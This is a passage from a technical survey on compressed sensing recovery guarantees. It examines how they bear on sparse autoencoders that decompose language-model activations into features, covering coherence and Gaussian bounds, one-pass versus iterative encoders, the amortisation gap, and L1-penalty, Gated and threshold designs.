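With $n$ much larger than $d$, coherence is at least about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the coherence bound never covers many more than $\sqrt{d}/2$ features. Doubling the number of features takes four times as many dimensions. Random dictionaries do far better, because large overlaps are rare and the small ones mostly average out. They need a number of dimensions proportional to

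$$k \log(n/k).$$

The logarithm of the number of possible supports grows at about this rate, so the formula roughly measures the information needed to specify which features are present. *A Unified Recovery of Structured Signals Using Atomic Norm* (2022) gives a lower limit of the same form for convex methods such as basis pursuit. An exhaustive search on exact data could succeed with a number of dimensions proportional to $k$, so the logarithmic factor comes from using a practical algorithm.

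For actual numbers the constants matter. *The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems* (2010) showed that, with a Gaussian dictionary,

$$2k \ln(n/k) + \tfrac{5}{4}k + 1$$

dimensions are enough for basis pursuit to recover a given sum of $k$ directions "with high probability". *Simple Bounds for Recovering Low-complexity Models* (2011) described this as the best bound known for problems of finite size. The probability is over the draw of the dictionary, for one fixed list of coefficients. It therefore concerns a typical activation, and one dictionary might still fail on some activations. Rudelson proved a bound in *Sparse reconstruction by convex relaxation* that covers every sum of $k$ directions at once, but it needs up to $11.7k(1.5 + \ln(n/k))$ dimensions.

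### The bounds for one realistic size

Take $d = 2304$, the width of the activations in Gemma-2 2B, and a dictionary of $n = 16{,}384$ directions. The Welch bound limits how low the coherence of any dictionary can be:

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{n - d}{d(n - 1)}} = 0.0193.$$

The coherence guarantee then requires $k < 26.4$, so it covers at most 26 active features even for an ideal dictionary. For a random dictionary it covers at most 4, because the largest cosine among the 134 million pairs is around 0.12, even though the typical cosine is about 0.02.

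The Gaussian formula allows 236 features. However, at that limit "high probability" means almost nothing. The theorem behind it assures success with probability at least

$$1 - e^{-(\lambda - w)^2/2},$$

where $\lambda$ is almost exactly $\sqrt{d} = 48$ and $w^2$ is at most $2k\ln(n/k) + 5k/4$. At $k = 236$ the difference $\lambda - w$ is below 0.1, and the assured probability is under 1%. An assurance of 99% brings the limit down to 201.

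| Guarantee for $d = 2304$, $n = 16{,}384$ | Largest $k$ | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half the spark, random dictionary | 1,152 | Uniqueness only, exact data |
| Gaussian formula, at its limit | 236 | A given sum, with almost no assurance |
| Gaussian formula, 99% assurance | 201 | A given sum |
| Coherence, ideal dictionary | 26 | Every sum |
| Rudelson's bound, random dictionary | 24 | Every sum, with high probability |
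| Coherence, random dictionary | 4 | Every sum |
| Coherence, one pair with cosine 0.9 | 1 | Every sum |

All of these numbers are limits on what has been proved, and recovery usually continues well beyond them. Bruckstein and colleagues tested a random dictionary of 200 directions in 100 dimensions. Its coherence was 0.424, which guarantees recovery of only a single feature, while the Gaussian formula allows 15. In 100 trials for each number of features, both OMP and basis pursuit recovered the true sum for every number up to 26.

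The last row of the table shows how fragile the coherence guarantee is. One pair of directions with a cosine of 0.9 lowers the bound on active features to $(1 + 1/0.9)/2 = 1.06$, however well separated the other 16,382 directions are. Candès's restricted isometry condition also fails, even for $k = 1$. The vector $d_1 - d_2$ has a squared length of 0.2 while its coefficients have a squared length of 2, so $\delta_2$ is at least 0.9. In *Greed is Good*, Tropp introduced a finer measure, cumulative coherence, which adds up a direction's actual overlaps with several others instead of counting the largest one repeatedly, but a pair this close still limits its guarantee to one feature.

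Close pairs probably do occur in language models. Vompa gives "Christmas" and "December" as an example of features that occur together and can have similar directions. Most activations contain neither member of a given pair, so the pair hinders recovery in far fewer activations than the theorem suggests. When both are present, they are hard to separate. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ have a cosine of 0.9 and both are active with strength 1, the activation has a squared length of 3.8. Approximating it with $1.9d_1$ alone leaves a squared error of 0.19, or 5% of the squared length. An algorithm with a 6% error tolerance would therefore return only one feature.

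### Inputs with different numbers of features

In all these theorems, $k$ is an upper bound. If a dictionary allows the recovery of 50 features, the same guarantee covers an input with 10, so compressed sensing gives no reason to fix the number of active features. But the inputs with the most features must also meet the condition, so keeping the average number within the bound is not enough.

For $n = 16{,}384$, the Gaussian formula gives 162 dimensions for an input with 10 features and 643 for an input with 50. A layer sized for the average of 30 features would have 417 dimensions, which is more than enough for the smaller input but too few to guarantee recovery for the larger one. If 90% of inputs have 10 features and 10% have 50, the average falls to 14, but the inputs with 50 still need 643 dimensions. In large problems, recovery also shifts abruptly from almost certain success to almost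 certain failure, so failures would concentrate in the inputs with the most features.

The inequality from the spark proof shows the same asymmetry. With the ideal coherence of 0.0193, the spark is at least 53. A sum of 10 features can then equal only other sums of 43 or more features, so it is the sparsest solution by a wide margin. For a sum of 50 features, the theorem does not rule out an equal sum of just 3. If such a sum existed, a search for the sparsest solution would return those 3 features instead of the original 50.

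Noise also has a larger effect on inputs with many features. Suppose the activation contains an unexplained part of length $\eta$, and basis pursuit is allowed to leave an error of that size. For 2,304 dimensions, the theorem in *The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems* limits the error in the coefficients, with 99% probability, to about $3\eta$ for 10 features, $5\eta$ for 50 and $19\eta$ for 150. All three inputs are below the limit of 201 features, but the answer is more stable when there are more spare dimensions.

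### Compressed sensing in the toy models

Elhage and colleagues used these results to bound how much superposition is possible. Their toy network compresses $n$ features into $d$ dimensions and must recover them with one linear map and a ReLU, whereas compressed sensing allows any recovery algorithm. If no algorithm can recover the features from $d$ dimensions, the toy network can't either, so a lower bound on $d$ gives an upper bound on superposition.

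The proof turns the network into a compressed sensing algorithm. If the network returns every $k$-sparse input with a small enough error, and its compressing matrix has the restricted isometry property, then the input can be recovered by keeping the $k$ largest outputs and refitting their values to reproduce the compressed vector exactly. By a known theorem, no such method works unless $d$ is at least a constant times $k\log(n/k)$. The restricted isometry assumption may not hold, because the toy network learns its own matrix and often omits unimportant features to represent others better.

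Elhage and colleagues describe sparsity by the probability $S$ that a feature is absent, which makes the average count $(1 - S)n$. With this in place of $k$, the requirement becomes

$$d \ge c\, n(1 - S)\log\frac{1}{1 - S}$$

for some constant $c$. At a fixed $S$, the number of features can therefore grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions.

This formula uses the average number of active features instead of an upper limit. That is justified for the toy data because each feature appears independently, so the number active on each input stays close to the average. With an average of 30 active among 16,384 features, fewer than one input in 10,000 would have more than 52. If features appear in groups, the largest counts may be much further above the average.

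### Algorithms that need the number and algorithms that don't

Some recovery algorithms must be told $k$. Iterative hard thresholding starts from zero and repeats the step

$$a \leftarrow H_k\big(a + s\,D^{\top}(x - Da)\big),$$

where $s$ is a step size and $H_k$ keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the others to zero. The bracket corrects the current coefficients according to the error they leave. A TopK encoder resembles the first of these steps, with learned weights and no corrections afterwards. CoSaMP (compressive sampling matching pursuit) also needs $k$. In each round it adds the $2k$ directions that best match the remaining error, refits all the coefficients by least squares and keeps the $k$ largest.

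If $k$ is too small, these algorithms have to leave features out. A $k$ that is too large does less harm than it does in a single TopK pass. With $k = 2$, the simple TopK encoder wrongly added $d_2$ to input A. Iterative hard thresholding with $k = 2$ and $s = 0.5$ starts with the same two directions, giving $d_2$ a coefficient of 1.2 and $d_3$ one of 1.5. The coefficient of $d_2$ then shrinks by about a tenth per step towards zero, while that of $d_3$ rises towards 3, because $3d_3$ alone reproduces the input exactly. When the input is noisy, some error always remains, and the algorithm uses the extra features to fit it.

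Other algorithms use an error tolerance instead of $k$. OMP can stop once the unexplained part is shorter than a chosen length, so it uses more directions on inputs that need more. On input A, it picks $d_3$ and stops. On input B, it picks $d_3$, then $d_1$, and stops with an error of zero. It uses the right number of directions for both inputs, but the support it finds for input B is wrong.

Basis pursuit denoising finds the smallest $\lVert a \rVert_1$ among all coefficients whose error is at most $\eta$. An equivalent form minimises

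$$\lambda \lVert a \rVert_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - Da \rVert_2^2.$$

Many sparse autoencoders use this kind of penalty. However, the $\lambda$ that corresponds to a given error tolerance depends on the activation, so an autoencoder with one $\lambda$ for all inputs doesn't apply the same error tolerance to every input.

A related method, homotopy, follows the solution as $\lambda$ falls, adding or removing one direction at a time. Bruckstein and colleagues report a proof by Yaakov Tsaig that, if the dictionary is incoherent enough and the sum is sparse enough, homotopy reaches the true sum in exactly as many steps as the sum has features, without needing that number in advance.

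The stopping rule matters more here than the algorithm. OMP can also run for a fixed number of steps, and choosing the ideal number requires knowing how many features are active, as Vompa points out for autoencoders built on matching pursuit.

### Estimating an unknown number

Using a tolerance requires knowing the noise level instead of the count. This helps if the noise is similar on all inputs, because one number then works for all of them. If the noise in each of the $d$ coordinates has variance $\sigma^2$, the best of $n$ useless directions lowers the squared error by up to about $2\sigma^2 \ln n$ by fitting noise. A further direction should therefore count as a feature only if it lowers the error by more than this. For 16,384 directions, the threshold is about $19\sigma^2$, or 0.8% of the total noise energy in 2,304 dimensions.

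Cross-validation does not require knowing $\sigma$. One could fit the coefficients to 2,000 of the 2,304 coordinates and use them to predict the other 304. Adding a true feature improves the prediction because the same coefficients apply to every coordinate. Adding a false one makes it worse, since its coefficient only fits noise in the first 2,000. The best number of directions gives the lowest error on the held-out coordinates. This works only if the noise in those coordinates is unrelated to the noise in the others.

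One can also estimate the effective count $(\lVert a \rVert_1 / \lVert a \rVert_2)^2$ before recovering $a$, but the usual method needs specially designed random measurements, and the measurements in a network's activation are already fixed.

None of these methods can find the true number of active features without an assumption about how small a feature's coefficient can be. Adding 100 features with coefficients of one billionth raises the count by 100 but barely changes the activation. An algorithm can estimate only how many features stand out from the noise.

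### Where network activations break the assumptions

The theorems assume the dictionary is known, but an autoencoder has to learn it, and small errors in its directions act like noise. Suppose each learned direction has a cosine of 0.95 with the true one. Approximating a feature of strength 1 with its learned direction then leaves a squared error of at least 0.0975. If the errors of different directions are unrelated, 10 such features leave an unexplained part of length 1, as long as a whole feature, and 50 leave one of length 2.2. A fixed tolerance that suits an input with 10 features would therefore make OMP keep adding false directions to an input with 50. A tolerance of about 10% of the activation's squared length would suit both.

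Elhage and colleagues suggested that anyone who knew all the feature directions could use compressed sensing to decompose an activation into its features. Klindt and colleagues also rely on compressed sensing theory for this step, and propose judging the result by how interpretable the recovered features are. The recovery theorems cannot be used to check whether the dictionary is right.

The theorems also tolerate very little noise if the aim is the correct support. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006) start *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* from the observation that the general problem must be unstable, and they prove stability only for sufficiently sparse sums over favourable dictionaries. For OMP, the condition for finding the exact support is

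$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right) - \frac{\eta}{\mu\, a_{\min}},$$

where $a_{\min}$ is the size of the weakest active feature. If the noise is half as long as that feature, the right-hand side is 0.5 for any dictionary, and the guarantee covers nothing. Take 10 features with strengths $1, 1/2, \dots, 1/10$ and the ideal coherence of 0.0193. The noise may then have at most 0.07% of the energy of the features. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 autoencoders leaves 34% of the variance unexplained at $k = 128$ with 131,072 latents.

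The comparison is too harsh because the theorem allows for noise that points in the worst possible direction. Random noise spreads over all 2,304 dimensions, and its largest inner product with any of the 16,384 directions is only about 0.08 of its length. But an autoencoder's reconstruction error isn't necessarily random. It may contain features that are missing from the dictionary, and these can overlap strongly with the dictionary's directions.

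Finally, activations may not be exactly sparse. They could contain a few strong features and a long tail of weak ones. Candes and Tao deal with such cases in *Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections*. If the $j$-th largest coefficient is at most a constant times $j^{-1/p}$, the error of the recovered coefficients is at most proportional to

$$\left(\frac{d}{\log n}\right)^{-(1/p - 1/2)}.$$

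For coefficients that fall as $1/j^2$, doubling the number of dimensions divides this bound by about 2.8. Recovery therefore degrades gradually, and the strongest features are recovered best. The guarantee covers the size of the coefficients but not which weak features are present, and in a long tail most features are weak.

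## What a single encoder pass can recover

Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) and iterative hard thresholding process each activation over several iterations, but a standard sparse autoencoder encodes it with one linear map and one selection rule. Statisticians call this amortised inference because one learned function replaces a separate search for each input. The recovery theorems for OMP and basis pursuit don't cover this kind of encoder, so guaranteeing recovery from a single pass requires separate conditions.

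### Choosing the support from inner products

Suppose the encoder uses the dictionary directions as its detectors and has no bias. Let an activation contain $k$ features with positive coefficients between $a_{\min}$ and $a_{\max}$. The pre-activation of latent $i$ is

$$p_i = a_i + \sum_{j \ne i} a_j\,(d_i \cdot d_j),$$

where the sum is interference from the other features. No overlap is larger than the mutual coherence $\mu$. A present feature receives interference from $k-1$ others, so its pre-activation is at least $a_{\min} - (k-1)\mu\, a_{\max}$. An absent feature receives interference from all $k$, so its pre-activation is at most $k\mu\, a_{\max}$. Every present feature outranks every absent one if

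$$(2k - 1)\,\mu < \frac{a_{\min}}{a_{\max}}.$$

At the ideal coherence of 0.0193 for 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the bound allows up to 26 active features if they are equal in size, but only 3 if the strongest is ten times as strong as the weakest.

When all active features have the same size, the condition is the same as the coherence bound for orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP). On exact data, OMP keeps its limit of 26 active features even when their sizes differ, because it subtracts the strong features before selecting the weak ones.

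The condition is somewhat pessimistic because it treats every interfering feature as if it had the largest coefficient. Using the actual coefficients gives

$$(1 + \mu)\,a_{\min} > 2\mu \sum_j a_j.$$

For features of size $1, 1/2, 1/3$ and so on, this allows 9 of them, although the weakest has a size of only $1/9$.

Makhzani and Frey proved a nearly identical theorem for their k-sparse autoencoder. In the notation above, they require $k\mu \le a_{\min}/(2a_{\max})$, which allows 25 active features of equal strength, or 2 whose strengths differ tenfold. They also argued that a trained k-sparse autoencoder must have an incoherent dictionary because its encoder finds supports that reconstruct the data, but this doesn't follow. Incoherence is sufficient but not necessary for the encoder to succeed, and a wrong support can reconstruct an activation perfectly, as happened with input B.

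### One count or one threshold

Even when the ranking is right, the encoder still needs a rule for how many features to keep. TopK needs the right $k$ for each input. A threshold doesn't need the count, but the same cut-off has to suit every input. The worst-case condition for a threshold has the same form, except that $k$ becomes the largest count on any input, and $a_{\min}$ and $a_{\max}$ become the smallest and largest active coefficients across all inputs.

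A single threshold can fail where TopK succeeds if some activations are stronger overall than others. For example, one input might have 10 active features of strength 1 and another 20 of strength 3. At the ideal coherence, TopK recovers the right features for both if k is set to each input's number of active features. But an absent feature could score as high as 1.16 on the stronger input, while a present feature could score as low as 0.83 on the weaker one, so no single threshold is guaranteed to work for both.

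The threshold can also depend directly on the number of active features. *Sparse Coding and Autoencoders* (2017) proves that a layer of ReLUs identifies the active features with high probability if its weights are close enough to a sufficiently incoherent dictionary. The theorem assumes a given number $k$ of active features and coefficients within a bounded range, and it uses a bias proportional to $k$. An input with 50 active features would therefore need a threshold five times as high as an input with 10.

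### When interference is random

In the worst case, every overlap is as large as possible and has the most harmful sign. Overlaps usually have mixed signs and partly cancel. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) analyses both cases for an encoder that applies a bias and a ReLU to the inner products, assuming that every active feature has strength 1.

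In the worst-case model, an input may have any set of up to $k$ features. An exact test adds up each unit-length direction's $k$ largest positive overlaps and the sizes of its $k-1$ largest negative overlaps. Some bias recovers every such set if and only if this total is below 1 for every direction. Replacing each overlap with $\mu$ turns the test into $(2k-1)\mu < 1$. Unlike the null space property, the test is easy to compute for a given dictionary.

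They prove that the limit is exact for a dictionary with more than $d+1$ directions whose overlaps all have the same, lowest possible size. The formula gives 26 for the dimensions used here, but no such dictionary exists at exactly this size, because $1/\mu$ would have to be an odd whole number and is 51.8. In general, the worst-case limit grows only like $\sqrt{d}$.

Their random model makes each feature active independently with probability $p$. The count then has a binomial distribution, which stays close to its mean $k = pn$ when $k$ is large. For low-coherence dictionaries that cover all dimensions evenly, one pass recovers the whole support with high probability when the mean count is up to order $d/\log n$. This is far better than $\sqrt{d}$ in very wide layers, but the constants are large. With success probability $1-\varepsilon$, the theorem requires

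$$k \le d\left(\frac{1}{8\ln(2n/\varepsilon)} - \frac{\mu}{6}\right).$$

With 99% assurance and the ideal coherence, this gives a mean count of about 12, even though $d/\ln n$ is 237. If the coherence is above 0.05, as it is for a random dictionary of this size, the right-hand side is negative and the theorem gives no guarantee.

Vompa proves a bound that does cover random dictionaries. It takes one set of at most $k$ features, fixed before the directions are drawn, and needs no assumption about how the count varies between inputs. Coefficients can be at most 1 in size. Without noise, every pre-activation is within $\epsilon$ of its true coefficient, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

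$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}.$$

If all active features have strength 1, an error below one half is enough to distinguish them from the absent ones. A single encoder pass can then recover up to 19 active features with 99% assurance, compared with 4 under the worst-case coherence bound for the same dictionary. Basis pursuit has a guarantee of the same kind for 201 features.

Unequal strengths also sharply reduce the number of features a single pass can recover. A step in Vompa's proof bounds the interference using the energy, which is the sum of the squared coefficients. For these dimensions, the bound guarantees recovery of the full set of active features only if each one has at least about 5% of the total energy. With strengths $1, 1/2, 1/3$ and so on, only three features meet this threshold. For example, a single feature of strength 1 typically has an overlap of about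 0.08 with the nearest of the 16,384 random directions, so a second feature of strength 0.1 would barely exceed the interference.

A guarantee of perfect recovery also doesn't show how bad the failures are. For a random dictionary and features of strength 1, the interference on each latent is approximately Gaussian with variance $S/d$, where $S$ is the number of features actually present. Vompa's simulations support this kind of approximation when failures are rare. The table gives estimates, based on this approximation, of how many present features a rule misses and how many absent ones it includes.

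| True count | TopK with $k$ = true count: missed / false | TopK with $k = 50$: missed / false | Threshold of 0.615: missed / false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 40 | 0 / 0 |
| 50 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.2 / 0.2 |
| 100 | 7 / 7 | 50 / 0 | 3 / 26 |
| 200 | 51 / 51 | 150 / 0.4 | 19 / 298 |

When 10 features are active, a fixed $k$ of 50 makes 40 errors that the threshold avoids. When 200 are active, the threshold adds hundreds of false latents, because interference grows with the number of active features while the cut-off stays the same. Knowing the true number helps, but a single pass still gets a quarter of the 200 features wrong.

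A threshold behaves differently if all activations have the same length. Vompa runs some experiments with RMSNorm, a common step in language models that rescales activations this way. The interference on absent features then has about the same size however many features are present, so one threshold keeps false latents equally rare on all inputs. But the present features become weaker as their number grows. If 10 equal features each have strength 1, then 100 equal features each have strength 0.32, and a threshold of 0.275 would miss about 27 of them.

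The best threshold can also move because the directions share some overlap. In Ivanitskiy and colleagues' random model, the bias subtracts the average interference, which depends on the mean number of active features. If directions had an average overlap of 0.005, absent features would receive an average interference of 0.05 on an input with 10 active features and 0.25 on one with 50. The midpoint between present and absent features would move from about 0.55 to 0.75. If the directions sum to zero, the best bias stays close to $-1/2$ at any realistic mean count.

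### Errors in the values

Even when the encoder chooses the right latents, it doesn't give them the right values, because interference also changes the pre-activations of present features. *The Persian Rug* (Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger, 2024) analyses this error in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues with very many features. Each feature is active independently with probability $p$, and its strength when active is uniform between 0 and 1. The number of active features again stays near its mean.

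In large trained networks of this kind, individual weights hardly matter. Every feature gets almost the same weight on itself and the same bias, and its interference looks like Gaussian noise. Cowsik and colleagues constructed a matrix with these statistical properties, whose regular pattern gave the paper its name, and its error matched that of the trained networks. When active features are few compared with dimensions, the squared error per feature is of order

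$$\frac{p^2}{d/n} = p\,\frac{k}{d},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $k = pn$ is the mean count. Since each feature is active with probability $p$, the error per active feature is of order $k/d$ and grows in proportion to the mean count.

They also show that no activation function that works on each latent separately, or filters out some latents, can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Replacing a ReLU with TopK is therefore not enough, because the values TopK keeps are still noisy. Basis pursuit could recover the same features without error.

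Cowsik and colleagues conclude that most of the error comes from estimating the values of features rather than from identifying which are present. This conclusion applies to squared error, which barely increases when a feature of strength 0.03 is missed, so the set of features identified as active may still be wrong. The model also can't show what happens when the number of active features varies widely between inputs, because independent features rarely produce such variation.

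These results concern an encoder that already has suitable weights. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ask whether minimising the reconstruction error makes an autoencoder learn the true features. They also assume that features are active independently, with probability $1-S$. They prove that an autoencoder with no bias and the same weights for encoding and decoding recovers the true features exactly as $S$ approaches 1, provided that no two true directions have a positive overlap and there are enough latents. With exactly as many latents as features, that solution is unique apart from the order of the latents. In this limit, almost every non-zero input has a single active feature, so the theorem does not address interference between active features or variation in how many are active.

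When several features are active, a single encoder pass can shrink their values or set them to zero. In one of Cui and colleagues' examples, three feature directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, with coefficients 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the encoder returns 0.3, 0 and 0. The three directions add up to zero, so coefficients of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 give the same activation, and no method could tell that the third feature was present. But a sparse search restricted to positive coefficients would find the first two features, while the single pass finds only the first.

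In a synthetic test with 200 features in 20 dimensions, Cui and colleagues found that each latent responded to fewer true features as the data became sparser. They conclude that full recovery is impossible "under realistic sparsity". This conclusion goes further than their model supports, because the model omits the bias that lets Ivanitskiy and colleagues' encoder recover many equal features at once.

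### The amortisation gap

The amortisation gap is the difference between the sparse code an encoder returns and the best code a search could find. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for every activation.

The three directions at 120 degrees show why one linear map can't always identify the active features. Suppose that at most two features are active and that their coefficients are positive, so the sparse code is unique. Feature 2's detector must stay off when only feature 1 or only feature 3 is active, however strongly, so its inner products with $d_1$ and $d_3$ can't be positive. But it must also turn on when a weak feature 2 is active alongside a very strong feature 1 or 3, so these inner products can't be negative either and must both be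 zero. Since the directions sum to zero, the detector's inner product with $d_2$ is also zero, and it can't detect feature 2. Adding a bias doesn't help, because a positive bias would turn the detector on for an empty input.

If all active features have strength 1, the encoder can recover the support. One active feature gives pre-activations of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, two give 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and in both cases a ReLU leaves only the active features nonzero. Recovery is impossible when the same encoder has to work for every combination of strengths.

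O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that an encoder with one linear map and one nonlinearity must have a non-zero amortisation gap, even though compressed sensing could recover the features. Their theorem covers inputs with at most $K$ active features, where $K$ is at least 2, and dictionaries with the restricted isometry property. The gap arises because the pre-activations come from only $d$ numbers, which is too few to place every sparse code correctly among $n$ latents. O'Neill and colleagues note that this doesn't contradict earlier proofs that ReLU autoencoders succeed on particular distributions, because their theorem concerns all sparse inputs.

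Their standard synthetic test has 16 features in 8 dimensions, with exactly 3 active on each input and strengths drawn from a normal distribution. TopK with $k = 3$ would therefore have the right number of active latents, and any errors would come from which latents it selects and the values it gives them. They compare a standard encoder, an encoder with extra hidden layers, sparse coding, and a search that uses the trained autoencoder's dictionary. They test each with the true coefficients known, with the true dictionary known, and with neither known, which helps separate encoder errors from dictionary errors. The more powerful methods inferred the coefficients substantially better with little extra computation. On GPT-2 activations, encoders with hidden layers could also give more interpretable features.

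Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, attribute more of the problem to the dictionary. They test whether autoencoders work on new combinations of familiar features. For example, the training data might pair feature 1 with feature 2 and feature 2 with feature 3, while the test data pairs feature 1 with feature 3. At most $k$ features are active at a time. They compare the autoencoders with FISTA, a method that repeatedly corrects the coefficients and shrinks small ones towards zero.

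With the true dictionary, FISTA recovered the new combinations almost perfectly at every size tested. Autoencoders did worse at every training set size, number of features and sparsity level tested. FISTA still did worse with the autoencoder's dictionary than with the true one, because many of the learned directions were substantially wrong. Using FISTA to learn the dictionary as well gave better directions in small problems, but failed when there were many features.

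The one-pass encoder may still be part of the problem. During training, it determines which directions the reconstruction uses and therefore which ones get updated, so its errors can distort the dictionary. A better search applied after training can't correct those directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues describe the bottleneck as the amortisation of dictionary learning.

The results are more encouraging on language models, where the test was how well a few recovered features could classify texts. On Pythia-70M, FISTA with a learned dictionary was the only unsupervised method to beat classifiers trained on the raw activations. On Gemma-2 2B, it beat TopK autoencoders on all eight datasets. This shows the recovered features are more useful, although the true support is still unknown.

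Vompa also compared encoders on real networks, training each with its own dictionary and a budget of 32. One encoder follows the TopK pass with iterative hard thresholding, and another uses matching pursuit. The last column shows how much the language model's prediction loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the real activation.

| Encoder | CLIP: variance explained | Qwen3-4B: variance explained | Qwen3-4B: added loss |
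| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK, one pass | 0.700 | 0.9989 | 0.100 |
| Hard thresholding, 4 rounds | 0.751 | 0.9989 | 0.098 |
| Hard thresholding, 16 rounds | 0.758 | 0.9988 | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 steps | 0.762 | 0.9990 | 0.041 |

On CLIP, four rounds produced most of the improvement. On Qwen3-4B, more rounds of hard thresholding made the predictions worse, but matching pursuit more than halved the added loss. Vompa attributes this to the language model's few very large coefficients, which matching pursuit can remove before selecting smaller ones. These large values may also explain why variance explained barely changes. Each round of hard thresholding takes about as much compute as a TopK pass.

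### Whether the gap grows with the true count

In theory, the gap between a single encoder pass and an iterative method widens as more features are active, as long as the iterative method can still recover them. In the estimate for random dictionaries, a TopK encoder given the true count makes almost no errors at 50 active features but gets a quarter of the features wrong at 200, where the recovery guarantee for basis pursuit still holds. Beyond some count, iterative methods also fail, and the gap can shrink again.

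Worst-case results also show a gap between linear and nonlinear recovery. Vompa and Barin-Pacela et al. both cite a theorem by Garg, Kleinberg and Peng about reading every feature's value with a fixed linear map. The number of dimensions this requires grows almost with the square of $k$, while the number required for nonlinear recovery grows roughly in proportion to $k$. For a million features with 100 active, Barin-Pacela et al. give about 20,000 dimensions for the linear map and 920 for nonlinear recovery, leaving out the constants in both formulas. The Gaussian formula for basis pursuit gives about 1,970 instead of 920, which is still far below 20,000.

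The experimental evidence that the gap grows is weaker. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found a gap at every sparsity level they tested, but they didn't show that it widens, and wrong dictionaries account for much of it. Vompa's synthetic experiments come closer to testing this. They use 1,024 features in 128 dimensions, with up to 49 active at once, and iterative refinement recovers supports better than a single pass. During training, the number of active features varies uniformly between 1 and $k$, but every test input has exactly $k$. The scores therefore measure how well an encoder selects features when its budget matches the true count, and exclude errors from a wrong budget.

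## Variable numbers from penalties and thresholds

An autoencoder can also let the number of active latents vary with the input, by activating each latent whenever its own pre-activation is high enough. An input with 50 strong features then activates more latents than one with 10. The ReLU autoencoders of 2023 worked this way, and so do two designs from 2024, Gated and JumpReLU. The three designs differ in how training sets the threshold and in how they compute the values of the latents that pass it.

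### How the L1 penalty sets the count

The ReLU designs add $\lambda$ times the sum of the coefficients, known as the L1 penalty, to the squared error. The calculation behind shrinkage also explains how this penalty sets the count. For a single feature of strength $a$, the loss $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$ has the derivative $-2(a - z) + \lambda$, which is zero at the shrunken value $a - \lambda/2$. If $a$ is below $\lambda/2$, the derivative is positive for every $z \ge 0$, so the best coefficient is zero. Together,

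$$z^* = \max(0,\; a - \lambda/2).$$

The penalty therefore removes every feature weaker than $\lambda/2$ and reduces the others by $\lambda/2$. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with $\lambda = 1$, in which a feature of strength 1 keeps only half its value. With the same penalty, a feature of strength 5 loses only 10%.

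If the features are orthogonal, the same formula applies to each one separately. An input with 10 features of strength 1 gets 10 active latents and an input with 50 gets 50, as long as $\lambda$ is below 2. The number of active latents therefore varies between inputs even though $\lambda$ is the same for all of them. Yao and colleagues group penalty-based designs with TopK as applying uniform sparsity to all inputs, but for penalty-based designs this is true only of the penalty.

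The L0 penalty avoids shrinkage because it adds a fixed $\lambda$ to the loss for each active latent, whatever its value. Keeping the feature at full strength then adds $\lambda$ to the loss, and leaving it out adds $a^2$, so the best rule is to keep it unchanged when $a$ is above $\sqrt{\lambda}$. *AbsTopK* (2025) uses one-step problems like these to derive all three common activation functions, ReLU from the L1 penalty and JumpReLU and TopK from the L0 penalty.

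The L0 penalty is harder to train with. A small change to a weight usually leaves the number of active features unchanged, so the penalty's gradient is zero almost everywhere.

### Separating selection from size

The Gated autoencoder keeps the L1 penalty but applies it only to the decision about which latents are active. Each latent $j$ has one detector $w_j$ and computes two numbers from it:

$$g_j = w_j \cdot (x - b) + b_{\text{gate},j}, \qquad m_j = c_j\, w_j \cdot (x - b) + b_{\text{mag},j}.$$

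The latent is active if the gate $g_j$ is positive, and its value is then $m_j$ (or zero if $m_j$ is negative). The scale $c_j$ and the second bias let training correct the value without changing the gate.

Since the on-off decision has no useful gradient, the training loss needs a substitute:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j \max(0, g_j) + \lVert x - \hat{x}_{\text{gate}} \rVert_2^2.$$

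The middle term lowers the gate values, and the last term raises the useful ones again because $\hat{x}_{\text{gate}}$ is a second reconstruction that uses the positive gate values as coefficients. This reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so the shrunken gate values don't distort the dictionary.

The extra reconstruction increases the compute for each training step by up to 50%, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared their design with ReLU autoencoders that had 50% more latents. They ran the comparison on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. The Gated design needed fewer active latents for the same effect on the model's predictions, and at many sites it needed about half as many. Its reconstructions were also no longer systematically too small.

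Correcting the shrunken values explains little of this gain. Freezing the encoder and decoder directions of a trained ReLU autoencoder and learning only new scales and shifts for the values removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap. The rest apparently came from directions that gave better reconstruction, which means that the L1 penalty had affected the learned dictionary as well as the coefficients. In a small blind study, however, human raters found the latents of the two designs about equally interpretable.

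### One threshold for each latent

Because the gate and the value share a detector, the Gated encoder is equivalent to a simpler one. The gate is positive exactly when $m_j$ is above $\theta_j = b_{\text{mag},j} - c_j b_{\text{gate},j}$. An encoder with this rule leaves a pre-activation unchanged if it is above the latent's threshold and sets it to zero otherwise:

$$z_j = \begin{cases} p_j & \text{if } p_j > \theta_j, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

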